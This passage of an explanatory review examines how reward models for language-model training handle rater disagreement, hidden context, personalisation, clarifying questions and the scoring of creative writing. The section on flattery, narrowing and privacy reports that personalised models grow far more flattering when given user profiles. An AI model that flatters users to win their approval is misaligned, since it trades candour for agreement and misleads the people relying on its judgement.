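Aouad and colleagues propose changing only the loss. Their sign estimator fits scores to agree with as many verdicts as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. If readers' values spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair always favours the answer with the higher average value, so this method recovers the right order. In a simulation with AI personas modelled on real people, its ranking differed from the population's true average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard fit. But values in the college example are lopsided, with many mild preferences on one side and a few strong ones on the other, so the sign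 estimator would again score B higher at k = 10.

Developers could also ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements the same huge gap in score. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. The labellers said this took about 6–10% longer than just picking an answer.

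A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on picks. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because only the first model had learned from the quantity being predicted. The payments were also hypothetical. To make the labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This preserves the difference between what a person cares about a little and a lot, but removes any difference between people who care a lot about everything and people who care about very little. That loss matters less for learning the preferences of one developer, which is how they treat the task, than it would for combining the wishes of many readers.

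Recording which judgements came from the same rater recovers other information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that types of rater cannot be identified from pairwise choices, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. The InstructGPT team collected such rankings but split them into pairs for training. Shirali and colleagues show that two judgements from the same person are enough for a rough correction towards the average value, but not an exact one.

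### What reward models do with divided pairs

The theory describes ideal fits. Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test how actual reward models score pairs that people disagree about. They trained the models from an 8-billion-parameter language model and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One of the models learned to predict the raters' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. When raters agreed on which answer was better, the model scored that answer 1.57 points higher on average. The average lead was 1.22 points on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. When most raters judged the answers tied, it was 0.86. The model's scores for pairs with strong opposing preferences were therefore closer to its scores for pairs with agreement than to its scores for ties.

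Part of the cause is that developers usually train only on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on every rater's choice, which in theory should shrink the gap on divided pairs. But on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, this lowered the average predicted chance of the preferred response winning from 79% to 67%. It made predictions more moderate in general without helping to tell divided pairs from agreed ones.

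They measured that ability with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. When they treated a small gap between scores as a sign of division, the Bradley–Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A general language model prompted to judge the answers in MultiPref named a winner about as often for diverging pairs (74%) as for agreed ones (73%).

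Even a reward model that fit the judgements perfectly would give two texts the same small difference in score whether each reader was torn between them or readers disagreed with each other about which was better. A developer may want to treat these two cases very differently.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible values for each answer, known as a distributional reward. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which together describe a bell curve. The loss when a rater prefers A to B is

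−ln Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, the prediction falls to 64%.

Comparing an answer with many others can reveal the spread in readers' judgements of it. An answer that everyone finds fairly good should beat nearly all poor answers and lose to nearly all excellent ones. An answer that a fifth of readers find worthless will lose about a fifth of its comparisons even against poor answers. A wide spread explains this record better than a low mean does. The spread represents differences in hidden context, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

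Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. If a developer combines the halves without recording which instruction the raters followed, that instruction becomes hidden context. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request wins when raters judge helpfulness but loses when they judge harm.

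To measure the effect, they calculated the share of the variation in value that the text of the answers explains:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

This explained variance was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. So the model attributed 47% of the variation in the combined data to something missing from its input, although it had no information that there were two sets of instructions. A second version, which spread each answer's probability over a fixed list of values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The order is the same, but the values differ so much between versions that they are useful mainly for comparing datasets under the same method.

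Mixing the labels also made the reward model less accurate on ordinary requests. A standard reward model picked the more helpful of two answers 72.6% of the time when trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 68.2% when trained on both sets, and 49.5% when trained on the harmlessness labels alone, which is no better than guessing.

A trainer can use the spread to optimise the policy for a low quantile of the score instead of the mean, such as the value that an answer's score has a 99% chance of exceeding. For a bell curve this is μ − 2.33σ, so an answer with a wide spread needs a much higher mean to match one with a narrow spread. In tests with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the reward models favoured such answers less often when ranking by this quantile. The loss in helpfulness was small, with accuracy on ordinary requests falling from 68.4% to 66.4% for the bell-curve version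 and not changing for the other version.

The method still doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If B wins 80% of error-free comparisons with A, the loss on that pair is lowest when B has the higher mean, whatever the spreads are. The formula also treats the values of the two answers as independent draws, although the same person judges both. A developer can use the spread to see that the college answers divide readers, but the means may still be in the wrong order.

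Zhang and colleagues improved the training by using ties and whether a preference was slight or significant, which the 2023 loss ignores. They also allowed one rater's values for two similar answers to rise and fall together. On MultiPref, their model's AUROC for finding diverging pairs was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best Bradley–Terry model. The 2023 loss reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, but it was clearly worse at predicting which answer people preferred. Even the best of these models would rank an agreed pair as more divergent than a diverging pair about 35% of the time.

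A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement often forms clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around an average. In the college example, B is worth 1.0 to most readers and 0 to the rest. The best-matching bell curve peaks at 0.8, a value that no reader holds. The paper's reward model can output distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often when raters were more divided over an answer.

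### Fixing the scale

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with learning a mean and a standard deviation from comparisons. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, as with ordinary scores, but so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 fit the data as well as means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10, so a standard deviation of 10 is meaningless by itself. The multiplication doesn't affect the explained variance, which is a ratio, because the multiplier cancels out.

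Their solution is to add labels that rate individual answers as bad, normal or good, depending on where each answer's value lies relative to two fixed thresholds, or anchors. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds determine the value's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1 must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of exceeding 0 is only 69%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

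Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets with divided votes, using labels from another reward model or from an LLM judge. When they trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 73.2% for an ordinary bell-curve model to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. Gains were smaller on a second benchmark, where the best anchored model beat the Bradley–Terry model by about two points with the two largest datasets.

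It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from fixing the scale, because the models without anchors did not receive the extra labels. The anchored models may have improved just by learning from a stronger scorer. The labels also came from one automatic score per answer, not from the readers who disagreed, so they can fix the units of the model's spread but add no evidence about how much people disagree.

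### What to do with a wide spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that trainers read answers with a wide spread before releasing a model, to find out what context might be missing. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the divided pairs or handling them separately during training. Reading the answers takes time, and removing divided pairs also discards reasonable disagreements, as it did in HelpSteer2.

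Optimising a low quantile is automatic, but whether it is sensible depends on why readers disagree. It suits an answer that is useful to most people and dangerous to a few, but it could make a condolence note much worse. Suppose the note with the joke about cards has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, because most mourners love it and some are hurt by it. The formal note has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The low quantiles are 0.10 and 0.48, so the policy would learn to send the formal note to everyone. Fang and colleagues found that selecting answers by lower quantiles improved results, but they judged those results with another single-score reward model, which could not show whether the answers had become blander.

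Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to rules that protect the least satisfied readers. Comparisons show how much more a group values one answer than another, but not the zero point of its scale. Adding 10 to all of one group's values doesn't change its choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid depending on the zero point, and they see equal weight for each person as the natural choice. A low quantile is not a weighted average, so the objection applies to it too.

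Averaging gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. This is right when a student needs to know about a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could also be "quite dangerous". If an answer mentions a rival religion, a small group enraged by any such mention could outweigh a large majority who found the answer mildly useful.

Neither rule works well for the condolence note. A policy that maximises the average would send the joke to everyone, including the mourners it hurts, while one that maximises the low quantile would send it to nobody. If readers disagree because they imagine different senders, including the sender's identity in the reward model's input would remove much of the spread in scores.

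## When the reward does not know the situation

The person requesting the condolence note mentions a friend, a death and a card game, but not how close the friends are or whether the family will read the note aloud at the funeral. Two raters who make different assumptions about these details can choose different notes and both be right, because they are judging different tasks.

### What prompts leave out

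Gaps like these are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a language model label 3,580 requests from five datasets that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each request could have more than one label. About 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would be acceptable. About 19% asked for an opinion, and 18% lacked essential information, such as which league's "best team" the user meant. 27% called for a specific, short answer.

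They then invented a situation for each of 1,881 incomplete requests. For "Is coffee good for you?", the situation might be that the user has high blood pressure. When people could see the situation while comparing answers, their agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. Agreement among LLM judges (general language models prompted to compare the answers) rose by 3 to 10 points. Evaluators also cited style less often as their reason, and some AI models that had lost to a rival now beat it.

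Seeing the situation makes people agree only modestly more, so much of their disagreement must have other causes. Some of the increase may come from the procedure, because people who saw the situation first had to check each answer against every detail of it.

### Infer the situation, then judge

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed splitting the reward model's task into two steps, first inferring the context and then scoring the answers within it. The context, which would otherwise be hidden, becomes an input.

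The total error splits in the same way. Let c be the true context, ĉ the inferred one, and the "gap" the difference in value between two answers. Then

|true gap − estimated gap| ≤ |true gap in c − estimated gap in c| + |estimated gap in c − estimated gap in ĉ|

The first term is the error in judging, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose that between friends, the joking note A is truly better than the formal note B by 1.5, and the model estimates 1.2. For a letter from a hospital, the model estimates −2. If it correctly infers that the note is between friends, its error is 0.3. If it wrongly infers that the note is from a hospital, its error is 3.5, of which 0.3 comes from judging and 3.2 from the wrong context. The second term would be zero if the model estimated the same gap in both contexts, as it might when comparing a note with a spelling mistake to the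 same note without one.

A more detailed context makes the text easier to judge, but the context itself is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could be "this user wants note A", which makes judging trivial but requires the inference step to solve the whole problem. The method is most useful when one piece of context can decide many comparisons.

Suppose that 60% of users want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one. A policy with one fixed preference can satisfy at most 60% of users, and it never satisfies the rest. Now suppose that a system infers each user's wish correctly 90% of the time and then judges correctly 95% of the time. It gets both steps right for 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of users, and two mistakes cancel out for another 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so it satisfies 86% in total. If the inference is equally accurate for both groups, the system satisfies 86% of each.

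If judging is 95% accurate, the inference must be right more than about 61% of the time to beat the fixed preference. A system that always inferred "brief" would be right 60% of the time and satisfy only 59% of users.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test the second step. Each item contains a prompt, two answers, and two contexts, each of which makes a different answer the better one. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student writing for a nutrition class should get the answer about vitamins and history, while a student preparing for a business competition should get the one about sales. Without the context, no model can do better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items, and people agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a check of 100 samples from each version. The next table shows accuracy with the context supplied. Its last column comes from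 a separate dataset, in which the context is a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

| Reward model | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| The ordinary model after training on reversed pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

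The models were better at applying a stated criterion than at working out what a situation called for. They also sometimes ignored the context. When the context called for rating poor answers higher, a model that followed the instruction would have matched the original preference on very few pairs. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the ordinary model matched it 65% of the time, the specially trained model 52% and GPT-4 Turbo 39%.

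Inferring the context was harder than using it. Chatbot Arena does not record users' situations, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the situation from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%, but that context may reveal the choice. The 90% inference rate in the example about brevity is therefore optimistic for a single prompt.

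The first step is easier with a record of the user's earlier choices. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo labelled pairs as five invented users would, then wrote a profile of each user from some of those labels. The trained reward model matched a user's labels 53% of the time with no profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the user's actual profile.

### Reward models that take instructions

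A developer who already knows the situation can write down what a good answer should do, so the reward model doesn't have to infer it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model to take a principle in plain language along with the prompt and the answers. The model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The same model can reward brevity for a customer-service chatbot and detail for a research assistant, without new preference data.

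They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. It ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model they started from and 82.5% for GPT-4.1, a much larger general model. A well-known reward model that was not trained to follow principles scored 63.0%. The correct rankings came from a consensus of four language models, and people only checked them, so the test partly measures agreement with other AI systems.

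A principle can also correct a known bias. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, Yu and colleagues told the model to put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation. The model scored 86.4% overall, while the best rival scored 83.9%. Principles that set clear priorities generally worked better than vague ones.

Having the reward model write its own principles is less effective. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the models' own principles barely improved their judgements. Filtering out poor principles raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons by a further two to four percentage points. So here too, the models were better at applying good principles than at coming up with them.

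The same pattern appears with user profiles. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. Each question has one generated answer that meets the list and one that avoids it. Adding the user's raw history to a reward model's input made it less accurate at picking the answer that met the list. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a second model first turned the history into a list of criteria. When the reward model was given the user's true list, accuracy was almost perfect.

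The best reward model in this benchmark scored 75.9% in its strongest subject area with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and what most people like. The pairs also differed somewhat in general quality. In questions on society and culture, human checkers rated the matching answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30. A high score on the benchmark is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a reward model personalises.

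### A zero point for "good enough"

Knowing the context does not tell a reward model whether the better of two condolence notes is good enough to send, because comparisons leave its scores without a zero point. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting raters reject every candidate. They treat rejection as one more option with a score of zero, and fit the scores so that

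r(answer) = ln(chance of choosing the answer / chance of rejecting them all)

Suppose that 50% of raters choose note A, 20% choose note B and 30% reject both. Then A scores ln(50/30), or 0.51, and B scores −0.41. For a harder request, 20% choose A, 8% choose B and 72% reject both, which gives −1.28 and −2.20. A beats B by 0.92 in both cases, so the two requests would look the same in an ordinary preference dataset. But only the first request has an answer that scores above zero, and so only the first has an acceptable answer. The quality needed to score zero also varies with the prompt, since raters may tolerate a small slip in a story but reject it in a factual answer.

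Some developers already collect this information and then discard it. According to Rho and Lee, one version of HelpSteer2 let raters indicate that neither answer was valid, but its creators removed those pairs when they cleaned the data.

A zero point matters most when a system generates many answers and returns the one with the highest score. The more answers it generates to a hard request, the more likely it is to produce a bad one that the reward model overrates. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the number of unacceptable answers that passed as acceptable rose from 104 with one candidate per request to 210 with 32. Generating the candidates in two batches and requiring a score well above zero reduced this to 63, but the stricter rule also lowered the share of acceptable answers that were approved from 95% to 66%.

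The evidence so far is thin, because the experiment used a very small model that continued film reviews and an automatic measure of positive sentiment in place of human raters. Human raters would also differ in their standards, so "acceptable" would mean acceptable to some mixture of them. This weakens the zero point as an answer to Shirali and colleagues' objection that comparisons cannot show which group is worst off. A group with high standards would reject more answers, and so appear worse served, even if it gained as much from each answer as everyone else.

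### Rewards for individual users

A personalised reward model treats the user as part of the context. Most users, however, compare far too few answers to train such a model from scratch.

The simplest method is to put the user's earlier choices in the reward model's prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use those choices properly by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The history then described someone with the opposite tastes, but about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the history, since it made them far more accurate on the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on clues such as which questions the user had asked, rather than which answers the user liked.

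*One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes another method, which combines several shared reward functions using a few weights learned for each user. Training on many users finds a starting point that needs few adjustments to suit a new user. In its tests on summaries of Reddit posts, each new user supplied 50 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues instead adjust a small part of the network directly. For each past comparison they change a matrix of weights, W, by

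W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is a list of numbers that represents an answer inside the network, v is a direction that raises the reward, and η is the step size. The update raises the scores of new answers that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the update, and 78% of predictions now changed in the swapping test.

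On one dataset this method predicted 75.4% of choices correctly, compared with 53.3% for putting the history in the prompt and 49.9% for a single shared reward model. On a second dataset, with four types of user instead of two, the figures were 64.0%, 60.5% and 58.4%. All the users were simulated. The shared model did no better than guessing on the first dataset, which left far more room for improvement than data from real people usually would.

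Gains on real people's choices are smaller. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to read a user's history, describe the user, write weighted criteria for the current request and score the answers. Writing new criteria each time matters because the same person may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones at home. The model predicted 72.7% of choices on a personalised selection from Chatbot Arena, compared with 67.2% for a shared reward model. On PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries, the figures were 65.3% and 63.3%. Three earlier personalised methods did worse than the shared model on both datasets, by 5 to 10 percentage points.

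In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 participants. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by only 0.13 percentage points at most, while a better shared model improved them by 1.11. Participants differed consistently in how much they cared about features such as length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate those differences well. The paper also cites a follow-up with 530 returning participants two years later, in which training on an individual's own data again added little.

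Differences in data and method help reconcile these results. *P-GenRM* used a version of PRISM that other researchers had filtered to keep users and requests for which personalisation seemed likely to help. Its reward model also generated reasoning before scoring, which the shared model did not, so some of its lead may not come from personalisation. But the user's own history did contribute. When *P-GenRM* scored answers using only the preferences of similar people, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%.

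Average gains can also hide large differences between users. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), users who give expressive feedback preferred answers based on their profile 62.8% of the time, while those who rarely respond preferred them 38.1% of the time. Replacing the profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the overall effect. The rest apparently came from having any profile in the prompt, even one that didn't fit the user.

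### Flattery, narrowing and privacy

The most serious objection to personalised rewards is that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A shared reward averages over users with opposing opinions, but a reward fitted to one person does not. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding flattery when it had no information about the user. Its score fell to 64.6 with a user profile and to 20.3 with both a profile and retrieved details about the user. These models only had the information in their prompts, and training a model on the user's own approval could plausibly make the problem worse.

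Developers could reply that they need only personalise some qualities, fitting length, tone and technical level to the user but scoring accuracy and candour the same way for everyone. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can follow such an order of priorities. These qualities are harder to separate when the user wants a moral judgement or political advice, because softening the tone can easily soften the verdict as well.

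Personalisation can also reinforce a user's existing views and habits by leaving other options out. The same study measured the share of useful suggestions that remained once a model had information about the user. For GPT-5.4-mini, this share fell from 86.5% to 46.9% with a full profile, and what the model left out varied with the user's social characteristics. The measure counts only the loss of useful options, not the narrowing that any recommendation is meant to do. The full profile seems to be the main cause, because the share was still 85.1% when the model received only retrieved details. This is a reason to supply less information, although even the retrieved details lowered the score for avoiding flattery, to 71.9.

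Privacy raises a different problem, because a fact can be true and seem relevant but still be unwelcome in some settings. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic surgery. It tests whether a system holds back private or irrelevant facts, and developers could reward the same restraint in training. This would prevent some embarrassing answers, but the company would still have to store the user's history. It would not need that history if the user described the situation in the request.

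### Asking the user

A system that is unsure what the user wants can ask. In the example with brief and detailed answers, a truthful reply from the user would raise the share of satisfied users from 86% to 95%. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption bothers users less than this nine-point gain benefits them. If the system could already infer what the user wants 99% of the time, asking would add less than one point.

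Ordinary preference data does little to encourage clarifying questions, because a rater who compares a question with a finished note sees the delay but not the better note that would have followed. Developers therefore reward the question for its later effect. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that continues the conversation with a simulated user, scores each possible question by whether the final answer is correct, and trains the model to prefer the questions that helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses two signals, one for the decision to ask and one for how well the question recovers the missing fact. For example, if a table covers 2018 and 2019 and the user asks for "the" figure, a useful question is which year they mean. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that rewarding both the timing and content of questions made models succeed more often in shorter conversations.

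Without such training, models ask questions at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what a speaker was referring to. It asked in 52% of clear cases but only 26% of ambiguous ones, and was no more accurate than when it never asked. Training on examples of good behaviour almost eliminated both errors. Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one run with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model learned to stop after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

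The reward for a question was easy to compute in those cases because they had correct answers, but asking about taste is harder. *PrefDisco* (2025) had 21 models ask users about their preferences before answering. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and task, the answers suited users less well than generic ones, mostly because the models asked too few questions or poor ones. Questions can also annoy users, and *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats asking for something the user has already said as an error, alongside confidently ignoring a sign that the user's wishes have changed.

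The wording of the question also matters. Chen and colleagues found that participants' concrete requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their general priorities did not. Asking "Should the note be two lines or a full page?" is therefore probably more useful than asking "How much do you value concision?" Users can also answer untruthfully, which matters little for a condolence note but a great deal when the question is why someone wants dangerous information.

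A model can sometimes cover several readings in one reply instead of asking the user for context. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) rewards a model for including all the valid answers when a request is ambiguous, and penalises invented readings when the request is clear. For a condolence note, the model could offer one draft with the joke and one without. The user can compare two short drafts faster than they can explain the friendship, though comparing two versions of a long report would be a burden.

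## Whether automatic scorers can recognise good writing

A developer who knows the situation behind a request still has to score the drafts. A program does most of this scoring during training, so the model will learn to write well only if the program gives good writing higher scores than bad writing.

### Three kinds of scorer

The standard reward model in RLHF is a classifier that gives each text a number without reasons. A generative reward model reads both notes and writes its verdict in words, usually after some reasoning. It might write, for example, that A recalls the father's humour while B could be about anyone. Developers train both kinds of model on people's preferences. An LLM judge also writes its verdict in words, but it hasn't been trained on people's preferences for the task.

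Generative models and judges usually compare two texts, so training methods that need one score per text require an extra step. For example, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) enters the answers in a double-elimination tournament and turns the results into scores.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that reward models reach 95% accuracy on the objective tasks in RewardBench, which involve safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. A scorer could reach that accuracy by spotting mistakes, even if it couldn't tell a moving note from a dull one.

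### Prose without obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts meant to test taste alone. Two writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, from poems to eulogies and meeting minutes, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual mistakes, or ignored the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

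A scorer's accuracy is the share of pairs for which it picks the text that the annotators preferred. Across both languages, four classifiers averaged 52.7% and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table lists all the reward models and two of the judges.

| Scorer | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, 7 billion parameters | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
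| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek version), 7 billion | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek version), 14 billion | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5 version), 7 billion | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
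| o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The researchers' results give little support to their suggestion that a scorer may need to reason before giving a verdict to model subjective preferences well. All three generative models write out reasoning, but in English two of them did no better than the best classifier. The support comes from one model, which differs from related models in other ways besides reasoning. Among the LLM judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08).

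The data also have problems. The English results for AceMath and the larger Skywork model are identical in seven of the eight genres, and so are their averages. This is almost certainly a copying error, so at least one of the models' true scores is unknown, and the average for classifiers is unreliable. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The preferred texts also vary three times as much in length (a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593). A scorer that just gave longer texts higher scores might therefore beat chance. The filter also may not have removed every plain fault, since the annotators' guidelines allowed a score of 1 for a response in the wrong language.

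The researchers emphasise how widely scores vary between genres. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores on Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 poetry pairs, and AceMath got two right. The results for English scripts are less likely to be due to chance. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%, or about 4 pairs in 23. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly less than once in 700 attempts. The judges seem to share preferences in scripts that differ from the annotators' preferences.

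### Retests and newer judges

Wang and colleagues tested a different selection of scorers on WritingPreferenceBench, and none exceeded 64%. A 32-billion-parameter generative model from the RM-R1 series scored 63.7%, far below the 81.8% reported for a much smaller model in the same series. They do not seem to have tested the smaller model, so its result remains unconfirmed.

They did test o3, which scored 62.3%, compared with about 46% across both languages in the original study. Since the judge and the benchmark were the same, the 16-point gap must come largely from how each team ran the test. The order of the texts is a likely cause, because many judges tend to favour either the first text or the second. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results, but *Beyond Correctness* does not mention doing this in its test procedure.

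Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, did use both orders when they tested more recent judges on 263 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model, scored highest, with 63.9% when its reasoning was turned on and 61.6% when it was off, a difference too small to mean much on 263 pairs. Written criteria hardly helped most of the judges.

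Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 11% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6, 46% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A judge that picks the same position both times is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair whatever its taste. If q is the share of such pairs and c is the accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = 0.5 × q + c × (1 − q)

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4% overall, which gives a c of 72%, while GPT-5.2's c is only 55%. Position bias therefore hid some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ability but does not explain GPT-5.2's low score. The pairs on which a judge is consistent may also be easier, so 72% is an optimistic estimate of how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash recognises good writing. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so these scores do not show how well the best judges of late 2026 would do.

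### Stories and upvotes

Scorers look much better on *LitBench*, a benchmark of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) treated the story with more upvotes as the better of each pair. They required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25%. The more popular story also had to be the later one, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

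Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on LitBench, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of the test pairs. A classifier and a generative model trained on LitBench both reached 78%. The generative model answered only "A" or "B". When Fein and colleagues trained it to explain its choice first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

How the reasoning is trained seems to matter. Fein and colleagues had their model imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on similar story pairs. A 4-billion-parameter judge was 60.0% accurate before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Reasoning judges trained this way beat judges that gave only an answer at every size tested. However, the verdicts counted as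 correct came from a larger model trained on the upvotes, so the scores measure agreement with another scorer. *UniCreative* (2026) also reports a good result for reasoning. Its generative model, which writes its own criteria for each prompt, agreed with people 80.7% of the time. The comparison scores suggest that the test set was LitBench.

Accuracy on Reddit stories carries over poorly to other writing. Fein and colleagues ran their best model on five sets of comparisons from other researchers, mostly of AI-written text and expert edits. It was right on 2,463 of 4,736 pairs, or 52%. They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the classifier ranked best and worst. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time.

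### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between benchmarks comes from training, since a model trained on 43,827 Reddit pairs has had many examples from which to learn to predict upvotes. But scorers without that training also do better on LitBench. Wang and colleagues ran the same scorers on three writing benchmarks. The middle column shows results for a collection from the same source as the five sets above.

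| Scorer | LitBench | Mostly expert-labelled writing | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (judge) | 76.2% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 76.3% | 63.0% | 59.7% |
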